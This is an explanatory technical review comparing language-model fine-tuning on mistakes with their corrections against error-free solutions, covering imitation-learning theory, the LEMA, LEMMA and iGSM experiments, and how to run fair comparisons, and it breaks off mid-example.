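# Fine-tuning language models on mistakes and their corrections, compared with error-free solutions

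## What the two kinds of training data are and how to compare them fairly

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on very large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. They then usually train it further on examples of the work they want from it. For mathematics, puzzles and planning, these examples are mostly worked solutions.

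Those solutions can all be error-free demonstrations, in which every step is correct, or some can be correction traces, which contain a wrong step or a wrong solution followed by its repair. There are reasonable arguments for and against including wrong steps in the training data when the goal is a model that gets answers right, and both arguments depend on how the training works.

### How the training works

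During training the model reads a text from left to right, and at each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a token that the model thought unlikely costs a lot and one that it expected costs almost nothing. For a problem x with solution tokens y₁ to y_L, the total is:

loss = −Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

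Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce this total. The preceding tokens in the formula always come from the training text, but when the model later writes a solution, the preceding tokens are its own, including any mistakes.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs this same procedure on a pretrained model with a chosen set of example texts. It trains the model to copy an expert, whose records supply both the situations and the responses to them (*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, 2026). For reasoning tasks, the examples normally include the intermediate steps as well as the answer, because models do much better when they write the steps down. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search, Fail, Recover* that these step-by-step solutions usually show the polished successful path and leave out the failed attempts that came before it.

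Two techniques recur in the experiments, loss masking and LoRA. Loss masking drops chosen tokens from the sum above but keeps them in the preceding text, so the model can read a wrong step without being trained to write it. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the original. This saves a lot of computation but limits how far the model can change, so a poor result with LoRA is not by itself evidence that the training data were poor.

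### One problem written four ways

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, sells 8 pencils, and packs the rest into 4 equal bags. How many pencils go into each bag?

| Format | Training text |
|---|---|
| Error-free demonstration | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Answer: 7. |
| Wrong solution, then a separate correction | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 + 8 = 44. 44 ÷ 4 = 11. Answer: 11. The second step of this solution is wrong, because the shop sold the 8 pencils. Corrected solution: 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Answer: 7. |
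| Wrong step repaired on the spot (retry data) | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 + 8, no, the shop sold them. 36 − 8 = 28. 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Answer: 7. |
| Return to an earlier step (backtracking) | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 + 8 = 44. 44 ÷ 4 = 11. But 4 bags of 11 need 44 pencils and the shop only had 36. Go back to 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Answer: 7. |

The formats differ in what the model has to do. After a complete wrong solution, it has to find where the error occurred. In retry data, the error is always the last thing written, so the model only has to recognise it and continue correctly. Backtracking is harder because the evidence of an error appears several steps later, so the model must also work out how far back to go. Beresnev and colleagues make this choice explicit by giving their model a special backtrack action that specifies the step to return to.

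Retry data have one adjustable quantity, the retry rate p. In the synthetic school problems of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a program inserts a wrong step before each correct step with probability p, and after each wrong step it inserts another with the same probability. This gives an average of p/(1 − p) wrong steps per correct step, which is 0.25 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.5.

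### The case for corrections

When a model is trained only on error-free solutions, none of its training examples show how to continue after a mistake. If it then makes a mistake while generating a solution, it has to continue from a kind of text that was not in its training data.

The standard formal version of this argument comes from imitation learning, the study of how a learner can copy an expert who makes a series of decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner trains on the situations that the expert gets into, and in those situations it departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. Writing J for the expected total cost, they give this bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work:

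J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the learner has T chances to slip, each with probability ε, and each slip can affect nearly T later steps. After a slip, the learner may be in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and in the worst case it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. The bound is tight, in the sense that on some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of the length.

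Now suppose that the learner has the error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself. Suppose also that a single departure from the expert's choice adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then the bound becomes linear in T:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

With T = 20 and ε = 2%, the first bound on extra cost is 8 units and the second, for u = 2, is 0.8. This improvement depends on two conditions. First, an expert must be available to say what it would do in the learner's situations. DAgger, a procedure by Ross and colleagues, relies on such an expert. It runs the current learner, collects the expert's choice at every point the learner reached, adds these choices to the data and retrains. Second, u must stay small, which holds when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. In the worst case u grows in proportion to T, and the advantage disappears.

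For correction traces in written mathematics, u is plausibly small, because a solver who notices a wrong line can write the right one underneath. The condition about the learner's own situations is harder to meet. If a program or another model invents the errors, the model in training may be one that would never make them, and the theorem then offers no support. Corrections of the model's own errors fit the theorem much better. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) takes this approach with agents (models that act over many turns with tools), on the grounds that small inaccuracies add up until the agent faces a situation absent from the expert's demonstrations.

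Later theory has also weakened the case against plain copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth is partly a product of how the older analysis measured error. The bound for plain copying grows only linearly with length if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and uses the same parameters at every step, and if the expert is deterministic and some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces it exactly. If the total payoff also has a fixed range, as with a problem marked right or wrong on its final answer, the bound depends on length only through the complexity of the class of models. Under these conditions, questioning the expert about situations the learner itself reaches brings no guaranteed improvement without further assumptions about the class of models.

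Real models probably violate some of these conditions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no setting of the parameters can reproduce the target, next-token training suffers errors that grow with length. The lower bound also covers the step-by-step objectives of interactive methods such as DAgger, so this limitation alone is not a reason to prefer corrections. An unreliable expert is a better reason. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose choice at each step is corrupted with some fixed probability. To match the uncorrupted expert from fixed recordings, a learner can need a number of recordings that grows exponentially with task length, but polynomial growth is enough if the learner can query the same noisy expert in the situations it reaches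 itself. This matters for solutions written by another model, which contain mistakes, and matters less for demonstrations in which someone has verified every step.

There is also direct evidence that errors in a model's context make its later answers worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum over many turns, looking up one word per turn. They then changed a chosen fraction of the model's past answers to wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the less often the model performed the update at turn 100 correctly, even though an update counted as correct if the new sum followed from the previous one. Larger models were no less affected. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, which may be due to their reinforcement learning (training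 on rewards for success) or to the removal of their earlier reasoning from the record. Results from one kind of model therefore need not hold for the other.

### The case against corrections

Next-token training has no notion of a step that is there only as a warning. The wrong step in a correction trace is a training target like any other, and lowering the loss means making it more likely. Ye and colleagues raise this danger themselves before they test it. At a retry rate of 0.2, a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would begin one step in five with an error. (They nonetheless report that mistakes with repairs in pretraining data raised accuracy in their setting.)

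Loss masking is the obvious remedy, and it is easy to apply when the wrong solution is a separate block. When errors and repairs alternate within one solution, masking requires knowing exactly which tokens are wrong. This information is available when a program inserted the errors, but it is much harder to get for ordinary text. Ye and colleagues also ask why masked data would be any better than clean data, since only the correct step remains in the training target. A possible answer is that the model is trained to produce the correct step with the error in its context.

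*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) isolates that difference. Four models attempted customer-service and online-shopping tasks, and an expert model marked each wrong action and supplied the right one. One version of the training removed the wrong action and trained on the correction. Another kept the wrong action in the context but not in the target, added a message that it was wrong, and trained on the same correction. Keeping the mistake raised success by only 1.3 points on average across the eight combinations of model and task, and nearly all of that came from one small model, which gained 5.5 points on both tasks. When the target also included the expert's written explanation of the error, the average gain over the version without the mistake was 8.4 points. The setting was favourable to the version without the mistake, because it too trained on situations the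 student model had reached.

The remaining objection is that a correction trace is longer than the clean solution to the same problem, so a fixed number of training tokens covers fewer problems. If wrong steps were as long as correct ones, a retry rate of 0.5 would double the length of a solution, and the tokens needed for 100,000 clean solutions would cover only 50,000 solutions with corrections. The loss is smaller in Ye and colleagues' data, where wrong steps stop after naming a quantity. But a variety of problems also helps a model learn, so corrections have to improve the model enough to make up for the problems they displace.

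### Error rate and repair rate

A small calculation puts the two arguments on one scale. Suppose a solution has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the model then puts a wrong step right with probability r. The solution comes out correct if every step is either right at first or repaired:

accuracy = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

As a hypothetical example, suppose n = 20 and e = 2%. A model that repairs none of its errors gets 67% of solutions right, and one that repairs half of them gets 82%. But if the training that teaches the model to repair errors also doubles its error rate to 4%, accuracy falls back to 67%. In general, training on corrections improves accuracy only if it multiplies the error rate by less than 1/(1 − r). This limit is 10 for a model that repairs nine errors in ten, but only 1.25 for one that repairs a fifth.

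*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the use of the r = 0 formula in debates about language models to Yann LeCun, who argued from it that the accuracy of long outputs must decay exponentially. The paper notes that this formula holds only when errors are independent. The general formula likewise assumes that e and r are constant and that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. The running-sum experiment shows that this assumption can fail, since errors already in the text made further errors more likely. In that case, a repair might help more than the formula implies if it prevents those further errors, or less if the abandoned error stays in the text and makes them just as likely. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which the model replaces a correct step with a wrong one.

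An experimenter cannot tell from final accuracy alone what a model has learned. A model with an error rate of e = 2% that makes no repairs scores the same as one with e = 4% that repairs half its errors. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to count errors and repairs separately.

### What has to be equal

If a model trained on correction traces beats one trained on clean solutions, the corrections are only one possible explanation. A matched comparison gives both models the same amount of training data, and a fair one has to control for more than that:

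- Training tokens. More text usually helps whatever it contains. Ye and colleagues gave both kinds of pretraining the same number of tokens, but when they added retry data to a model that had already finished clean pretraining, that model had seen twice as many. They say so, and ran a further comparison with double the retry data.
- The number of different problems. Because correction traces are longer, this cannot be equal at the same time as the number of tokens. With equal tokens the corrections have the handicap of fewer problems, and with equal problems they have the advantage of more text. A win for corrections on equal tokens is therefore the more convincing one. Ideally an experiment reports both.
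- Help from a stronger model. If a better model writes the corrections, the student may be learning that model's mathematics, and clean solutions from the same model are the proper comparison. Access to answers counts as help too. In the experiment of Zeng and colleagues the expert could see reference actions and grading criteria, and withholding these lowered the students' success by 7.5 points on average. Their largest student improved even though it served as its own expert, but in that role it still had the privileged information.
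- Tokens spent when answering. A model that backtracks writes more per problem. The clean model could use the same budget to write several solutions and take the most common answer, so a comparison that gives it one short attempt understates what it can do. Beresnev and colleagues record generated steps, output length and the number of backtracks alongside accuracy, which at least makes the difference visible.

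Zeng and colleagues come close to this standard in one respect, because all their versions used the same student records and expert annotations and differed only in how they treated the wrong actions. However, the explanations made the training targets longer, so the token counts were not equal.

### Avoidable and unavoidable errors

Whether clean data could ever be enough depends on the task. In the school problems of Ye and colleagues, the typical wrong step is an attempt to compute a quantity before the quantities it depends on. The problem statement contains everything needed to avoid this error, so better training could in principle reduce the error rate to zero. Sudoku is similar because the full grid is visible from the start, although ruling out a wrong entry may take a lot of reasoning.

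Beresnev and colleagues built a task in which errors are unavoidable. The model has to find its way through a network of points but sees only the moves that lead out of its current position. A legal move may lead to a dead end several moves later, which no amount of skill could have predicted. A clean demonstration therefore shows a series of lucky guesses. With five forks and one good branch out of two at each, a solver that cannot go back succeeds on average once in 32 attempts, while one that returns to the right fork after every dead end always succeeds. Clean training cannot lower the error rate below what guessing allows, so the result depends on the repair rate. Corrections should produce a large gain on a task like this, but that gain is weak evidence about school mathematics, where the solver could have avoided the error.

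## Mathematics: corrections written by a stronger model

For most written mathematics, no program can check whether each step is valid, so researchers usually have a stronger model find the wrong step and correct it. The experiments mostly use the same two sets of problems. GSM8K contains school word problems, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. MATH contains harder competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Both include final answers, so a program can at least reject a correction that ends in the wrong answer.

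### Corrections as a separate exercise

An, Ma and colleagues (2023) built an early dataset of this kind with a method called LEMA, described in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*. They sampled solutions from several models, including LLaMA and GPT models, and kept those with wrong final answers. They then had GPT-4 identify the wrong step in each solution, explain the error and rewrite the solution from that step on. They kept only the corrections that reached the right answer, which left 12,523 mistake-correction pairs for GSM8K and 6,306 for MATH.

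In one pair, Courtney has a jar of 80 marbles, a second jar with twice as many, and a third with a quarter as many as the first. The wrong solution correctly finds that the other two jars hold 160 and 20 marbles, but adds only these for a total of 180. GPT-4's correction identifies the error in step 3, explains that the sum leaves out the first jar, and rewrites the step as 80 + 160 + 20 = 260.

Before generating corrections on a large scale, An and colleagues read 50 written by GPT-4. They rated 35 as excellent, 11 as good (a sound diagnosis, but a rewritten solution that did not quite follow on from the earlier steps) and 4 as poor. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the corrections instead, nearly half of a sample of 20 were poor. Checking the final answer does not catch every bad correction. In one poor example they print, GPT-4 marks a correct step as the error but still reaches the right answer,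 38. Some of the training pairs therefore probably contain wrong explanations.

GPT-4 also failed to correct many solutions. On MATH, it corrected 37.5% of the wrong solutions by LLaMA-2-70B but only 8.0% of its own, perhaps because it made its own errors on harder problems. Its success rate fell steeply as problems got harder, so it produced few usable corrections for the hardest ones.

According to the appendix, the prompt for each pair contains the question, the whole wrong solution and a statement that the solution is wrong. The target contains the explanation and the corrected steps. The loss is computed only on the target, which has the same effect as loss masking, so LEMA does not train the models to write the errors.

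At test time the models receive only a question and the usual instruction to solve it, and they write no corrections. Any gain is therefore in first-attempt accuracy and comes from a lower error rate, not a higher repair rate. For a four-step problem, a rise in accuracy from 81.4% to 83.5% corresponds to a fall in the error rate per step from about 5.0% to 4.4%.

### Matching the amount of data

The clean baseline was a strong one, because GPT-4 wrote most of it. For GSM8K, An and colleagues added 24,948 of GPT-4's solutions to the original training set, for about 32,000 in total. The LEMA models trained on these solutions plus the corrections, about 45,000 examples. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

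| Model | GSM8K, clean only | GSM8K, with corrections | MATH, clean only | MATH, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4 | 83.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 76.2 | 77.9 | 19.7 | 20.8 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8 | 71.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9 | 65.7 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.6 | 54.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 |

All of these models trained for 2,000 steps on batches of 96 examples, so including corrections did not add training time. However, the corrections made the training data more varied, since the clean models went through a smaller set of examples more often.

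An and colleagues removed this advantage for GSM8K in two ways. First, they replaced 13,000 of the LEMA model's clean solutions with corrections, so that both models trained on 32,000 examples. Second, they turned every correction into an ordinary clean solution and added these to the clean model's data, so that both trained on 45,000. The second control is especially useful because both models get the same problems and repaired solutions, but only the LEMA model gets the wrong attempts and explanations. Corrections still helped four of the five models. LLaMA-2-7B was the exception, and An and colleagues conclude from this that stronger models learn more from mistakes. One failure in the smallest model is weak support for that conclusion, especially as LLaMA-2-13B gained more on GSM8K than LLaMA-2-70B did in the main comparison.

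Corrections are also slightly longer than clean solutions, so the LEMA data had 5.8 million training tokens, compared with 5.4 million for the clean data. This count seems to cover only the targets, not the wrong solutions in the prompts. An and colleagues sampled more clean solutions until the totals were equal. LLaMA-2-70B then scored 82.1% with clean data and 83.5% with corrections, while LLaMA-2-13B scored 64.2% with clean data and 65.7% with corrections. With 6.8 million tokens of clean data, LLaMA-2-70B still scored only 82.2%. Adding solutions to the same problems had evidently stopped helping, though new problems might have helped more. Other researchers trained MetaMath-70B on about 400,000 clean examples, and it scored 26.6% on MATH, compared with 25.0% for LLaMA-2-70B with LEMA.

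### How much of this could be chance

If a model has a true accuracy p, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.82 and n = 1,319, this is 1.06 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 1.5 points. The equal-token gain for LLaMA-2-70B is 1.4 points, or about 18 questions, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

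The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both models answered the same questions. The standard error of the difference is roughly (√d)/n, where n is the number of questions and d is the number that exactly one of the two models gets right. If d is a tenth of n, the standard error is 0.9 points and the gain is 1.6 standard errors. If d is a twentieth of n, the standard error is 0.6 points and the gain is 2.3 standard errors. The gain for this model may or may not be due to chance.

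The way An and colleagues chose which scores to report adds to the uncertainty. They saved each model every 100 steps, tested all 20 versions and reported the best score. This raises the scores on both sides of the comparison and may favour whichever side fluctuates more. For LLaMA-2-70B on GSM8K, the averages of the three best versions show nearly the same gap (81.3% against 83.4%), but they come from the same training run and the same selection.

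All five models improved on GSM8K, which is better evidence than any single gain. If corrections had no effect, five independent models would all improve about one time in 32. These models were not fully independent, since they were trained on the same corrections and evaluated on the same test. A real gain of one or two points still seems most likely.

### GPT-4's explanations as extra teaching

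Even if the gain is real, the wrong solutions may not be the cause. GPT-4's explanations of why a step is wrong also teach mathematics, and the clean models were not trained on such explanations. When An and colleagues left out parts of the corrections used to fine-tune LLaMA-2-70B, accuracy dropped significantly without the explanations. It also dropped without the corrected solutions, but leaving out which step was wrong made little difference. A stricter control would also train the clean model on explanations, such as notes on why each correct step is right.

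An and colleagues suggest that the comparison between right and wrong solutions is what helps. As evidence, they show that LEMA widens the gap between how surprising wrong solutions are to a model and how surprising right ones are. But they measured this gap on the correction data, and the LEMA models had already trained on the corrected solutions in it, so the wider gap may partly reflect memorization.

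*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares repairs with and without explanations, although it uses preference training instead of SFT. Preference training teaches a model to favour one continuation over another. In this paper, both continuations follow a wrong step. The preferred one flags the error and repairs it, while the rejected one continues from the error. One version of the preferred continuation includes an explanation from GPT-4o between the flag and the repair, and the other omits it. Across seven models and four benchmarks, the explanations added only about 0.3 points on average.

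Models trained on repairs without explanations scored about 1.0 point higher on average than models from the preceding stage of training, which taught them to prefer correct steps but included no repairs. The repair models also trained for four more passes over 8,416 pairs, so the comparison is not matched. The gains on GSM8K and MATH were only about 0.4 and 0.2 points, and much of the average gain came from a benchmark with 272 questions.

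These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Zeng and colleagues, whose agents gained far more from the expert's explanations than from seeing the mistake. The training method and the task differ, so the value of explanations may depend on either. LEMA's gain could still plausibly come from the explanations rather than the mistakes.

### More correction data and the limits of LoRA

The results in the table above come from QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights. To compare QLoRA with full fine-tuning on more correction data, An and colleagues had GPT-4 write new problems modelled on 10,000 draws from the problems in the correction set. They took the majority of three GPT-4 answers as the solution to each new problem, and collected errors and corrections as before. They then did a second round from the same starting problems.

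On the original MATH problems, QLoRA and full fine-tuning gave about the same accuracy. As the set of problems grew, full fine-tuning improved considerably and QLoRA only slightly. With the added problems, the MATH score of LLaMA-2-70B rose from 25.0% to 29.3%. An and colleagues suspect that correcting mistakes is too indirect a way to learn problem solving when only a small set of weights is trained. But they report the trend only for training with corrections, so it is unclear whether QLoRA would have gained just as little from the same amount of new clean data. In the synthetic experiments described later, Ye and colleagues also found LoRA inadequate for retry data.

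### Error and repair in one solution

A LEMA model learns to correct a solution when asked, but it does not learn to stop and correct its own while writing it. In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions that contain both an error and its correction. Each text begins as an ordinary solution and reaches a wrong step, followed by a short remark that something is off and then a correct solution.

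Some of the errors come from wrong solutions that LLaMA3-8B wrote to the training problems, and GPT-4o invented the others. To make the invented errors realistic, Pan and colleagues first had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of several models. Misread questions, misapplied formulas and calculation errors were the most common, in similar proportions across models. For each problem, they drew a type of error from this distribution and asked GPT-4o to play a careless student who makes such an error and carries on to a wrong answer. They did not raise the sampling temperature (which makes a model's choices more random) to generate errors, because this produced nonsense that models rarely write in normal use.

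GPT-4o then marked the first wrong step, and Pan and colleagues cut everything after it. The wrong step appears to remain a training target, unlike in LEMA.

Pan and colleagues used two kinds of repair. In "Fix & Continue", the stronger model replaces the wrong step and continues from there. In "Fresh & Restart", it criticises the attempt and solves the problem again from the beginning, which helps when the approach was valid but laborious. For example, a problem might give x + y = √3 and x² + y² = 5 and ask for x³ + y³. A solver who first works out x and y has to cube awkward roots, and can easily make another mistake after fixing one. Factoring the sum of cubes gives 6√3 in a few lines. After a final check of the answers, the team had 88,900 correction traces for about 15,000 problems.

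The closest clean baseline is a set of 88,620 step-by-step solutions by GPT-4o. These average 620 tokens, against 623 for the correction traces, so the total amounts of text differ by less than 1%. The last two columns of the table below give averages over seven benchmarks, five of which use problems from outside the training sets.

| Model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, LEMMA | MATH, clean | MATH, LEMMA | Average, clean | Average, LEMMA |
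|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 72.1 | 79.2 | 31.8 | 38.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 77.8 | 80.4 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 65.2 | 70.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 80.8 | 30.9 | 34.5 | 54.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 83.8 | 87.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 | 73.7 | 77.2 |

Most of these gains are much too large to be sampling noise. LLaMA3-8B's gain of 6.5 points on the 5,000 MATH questions is about seven standard errors. Pan and colleagues also reran LEMA on this model with GPT-4o as the corrector. The resulting model scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 32.8% on MATH, 3.0 and 1.0 points above the clean baseline. These gains are close to those An and colleagues found for older models.

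Longer answers are unlikely to explain the result either. The clean LLaMA3-8B model scored 38.8% when it wrote 32 solutions to each MATH problem and gave the most common answer. The LEMMA model scored almost as much, 38.3%, from a single attempt, and 53.1% with 32 attempts.

The two datasets are less closely matched in other respects. Pan and colleagues kept only the correction traces that ended in the right answer, but they describe no such filter for the clean solutions. If GPT-4o solved some problems wrongly, the clean data contained uncorrected errors. The mix of problems probably differed too, because the student's own errors can come only from problems it sometimes gets wrong, and so the correction traces would tend to cover harder problems.

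That tilt could have a large effect on the scores. Pan and colleagues also tested 90,700 clean solutions from DART-Math, a dataset with more solutions for harder problems. LLaMA3-8B trained on these scored 81.7% on GSM8K and 42.6% on MATH, higher than with LEMMA. When they weighted their correction traces towards hard problems as well, the scores rose to 83.1% and 44.8%. The advantage of corrections over clean data was then 1.4 and 2.2 points, far less than the 7.1 and 6.5 points in the table. A different teacher wrote the DART-Math solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections either, but it gives reason for caution about the larger gaps.

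Pan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the teacher with an open model, LLaMA-3.1-Nemotron-70B. The average for LLaMA3-8B fell to 61.3%, still 3.0 points higher than with training on GPT-4o's clean solutions. The gain therefore does not require GPT-4o's corrections, but it might still require a teacher much stronger than the student, since the open model has 70 billion parameters and the student has 8 billion.

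### Which errors and which repairs

Variations on the training data made almost as much difference as the choice between clean solutions and corrections. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions by GPT-4o | 72.1 | 31.8 | 58.3 |
| LEMMA | 79.2 | 38.3 | 62.4 |
| LEMMA with only the student's errors, about 90,000 texts | 74.3 | 32.1 | 58.6 |
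| LEMMA without restarts, about 90,000 texts | 75.7 | 34.1 | 59.9 |
| LEMMA with the full wrong solution left in | 69.4 | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Intrinsic Self-Correction | 70.8 | 33.4 | 57.0 |

Correction traces built only from the student's errors were barely better than clean solutions. This is surprising because imitation learning theory supports corrections in situations that the learner itself reaches. Pan and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of variety in the student's errors. Another possibility is that the traces with invented errors contain more of the teacher's writing, because GPT-4o also wrote the correct steps before those errors. The theory also concerns the errors that a model makes after training, and by then the student may have stopped making some of the errors collected beforehand.

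Leaving the full wrong solution in the training text lowered MATH accuracy to 22.8%, 9 points below the clean baseline. This would be expected if the model learns to write whatever is in its training target, since these texts contain many more wrong steps for each correction. Pan and colleagues' 1,024-token limit on outputs may also have contributed, because a model that writes out an entire wrong solution first is more likely to run out of space.

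Pan and colleagues used GPT-4o to rebuild Intrinsic Self-Correction, an earlier method by other researchers that also pairs attempts with correct solutions. Its 86,780 texts were longer on average than the clean ones, yet its average score was below the clean baseline for all four models and fell to 24.3% for Mistral-7B. Pan and colleagues may not have gotten the best results from a rival method, but together with the ablations, this suggests that correction traces can do worse than clean solutions if their format is wrong.

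More recent work returns to the student's errors and tries to choose better corrections for them. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) criticise LEMA and LEMMA for treating all errors alike and for training on corrections that a small model cannot reproduce. They sample the student several times on each problem. If at least 60% of the answers are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong answers agree, they call the failure stubborn and ask the teacher to address the misconception from several angles. They ask for a complete structured solution if the wrong answers are scattered, and for the smallest possible fix if errors are only occasional.

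The teacher writes several candidates, and Zhu and colleagues pick the one whose opening the student finds most probable:

score = (1/|W|) Σ log p(cᵢ | q, p, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the problem, p the correct part of the student's attempt, c the teacher's continuation and W the first eight sentences of c. The score covers only W because later steps are easier to predict once the solution is correct again. The context leaves out the student's wrong step, so the score measures how readily the student would take the right step in the first place, not how readily it would recover from the wrong one.

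Zhu and colleagues put the student's wrong solution in the prompt in 90% of their training examples, as in LEMA, and the target is a short diagnosis followed by the corrected solution. The remaining 10% contain only the problem and the corrected solution. They report that their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared, for two student models on five benchmarks. Because the method changes the choice of problems, the teacher's instructions and the selection of answers together, this result is better evidence about how to build good corrections than about whether a student needs to see errors at all.

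### Whether the models repair their own errors

Pan and colleagues report that LEMMA models leave fewer errors of every common type in their finished solutions, but this count does not separate errors the models avoided from errors they repaired. The seven sample outputs in the paper are mixed. In a problem about two people's ages, the model sets up a wrong equation, gets a fractional age, rejects this as implausible and starts again correctly. In four of the samples, however, it reconsiders its work when nothing is wrong. In one of these, it computes three correct prices, writes that it has made a mistake, and then adds them up. In another sample, about the area of a triangle, it derives 25√2, then 50, and finally gives the right answer of 25 without justification.

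In a more direct test, the models had to correct a wrong solution they were given. LLaMA3-8B succeeded 84.7% of the time after LEMMA training, 80.0% after training on clean GPT-4o solutions, and 66.1% after training on the original GSM8K and MATH solutions. The model evidently learned much of this skill from the clean GPT-4o solutions too.

Models can also get better at predicting corrections without getting better at repairing wrong solutions. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a small pilot with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The baseline was on-policy self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own attempts, guided by a teacher that can see the solution. The pilot replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of this training with SFT on verified corrections. The more corrections the models trained on, the better they predicted corrections to new problems. But when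 continuing from a wrong partial solution, they scored below the baseline at all three proportions. The pilot tested the two models on only 25 and 20 held-out questions, and its baseline was not SFT on clean solutions, so it does not show that clean data would have been better.

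## Synthetic school mathematics: training from scratch on errors and repairs

In the experiments with teacher-written corrections, a stronger model supplied the repairs and many of the errors, so the student may have learned mathematics from its teacher as well as from the mistakes. In an August 2024 study, Ye and colleagues used a program instead of a teacher model to write the problems, solutions, errors and repairs. ICLR, a machine learning conference, published a shortened version in 2025.

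The researchers did not use GPT-4 for this because it could not reliably produce or correct errors. In one example, GPT-4o could continue to justify a wrong line even after they told it which line was wrong. They also trained their models from scratch so that earlier training on unknown text could not affect the comparison.

### The iGSM problems

The problems come from iGSM, a synthetic imitation of GSM8K that Ye and colleagues had built for a paper published a month earlier. Each problem describes a small invented world, such as schools that contain classrooms that contain backpacks. Most quantities have a sentence that defines them in terms of a few others, and these sentences appear in shuffled order. The solver has to infer the other quantities, for example by combining the number of classrooms in a school with the number of backpacks in each to find the school's total.

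A quantity can be computed once everything it depends on has a value. The dependencies are never circular, so a valid order always exists, and the hard part is finding it. The arithmetic is deliberately easy. All calculations are modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept (17 + 13 = 30 becomes 7), and the solutions break longer sums into operations on two numbers. They also leave out all quantities that aren't needed for the answer.

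The number of operations measures how hard a problem is, and the harder tests use longer problems than any in training. Medium problems have up to 15 operations in training and 20 to 23 in the harder tests, while hard problems have up to 21 and 28 to 32. Each family comes in two versions, with the question before or after the description, and some tests take a long problem and ask about a different quantity. This gives 30 test sets, and each score comes from 4,096 problems. No solution template (a solution with its names and numbers removed) appears in both training and testing. In 2024, GPT-4 could not solve problems of this kind with more than ten operations, even with worked examples in its prompt.

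The model was small, a modified GPT-2 with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. It was trained on up to 39 billion tokens of medium problems or 52 billion tokens of hard ones, and the program generated new problems throughout. After training on error-free solutions, it solved about 99% of test problems as long as the longest in its training data.

### How the program inserts errors

Each line of a solution starts with the name of a quantity, followed by its calculation. If the model names a quantity that is not ready to be computed, it cannot complete the line correctly, and in ordinary generation it cannot delete what it has written. Ye and colleagues report that naming a quantity too early is the most common reasoning mistake their models make, and that GPT-4 makes it too.

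The inserted errors are of the same type. Each consists of the name of a randomly chosen quantity that is not ready, followed by a special token, BACK. Because the program draws again after every error, the chance of at least k errors before a given line is pᵏ, where p is the retry rate. The sum of these chances gives the average number of errors per correct line:

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

The paper prints a solution at p = 0.5 to a problem with seven operations, which asks how many backpacks Central High has:

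| Inserted errors, each followed by BACK | Correct line |
|---|---|
| none | School daypacks per dance studio = 17 |
| School daypacks per film studio | Messenger backpacks per film studio = 13 |
| Central High's classrooms; Central High's backpacks | Central High's film studios = 17 + 13 = 7 |
| none | School daypacks per film studio = 12 + (13 + 7) = 9 |
| Riverview High's dance studios | Backpacks per film studio = 9 + 13 = 22 |
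| Riverview High's dance studios | Central High's backpacks = 7 × 22 = 16 |

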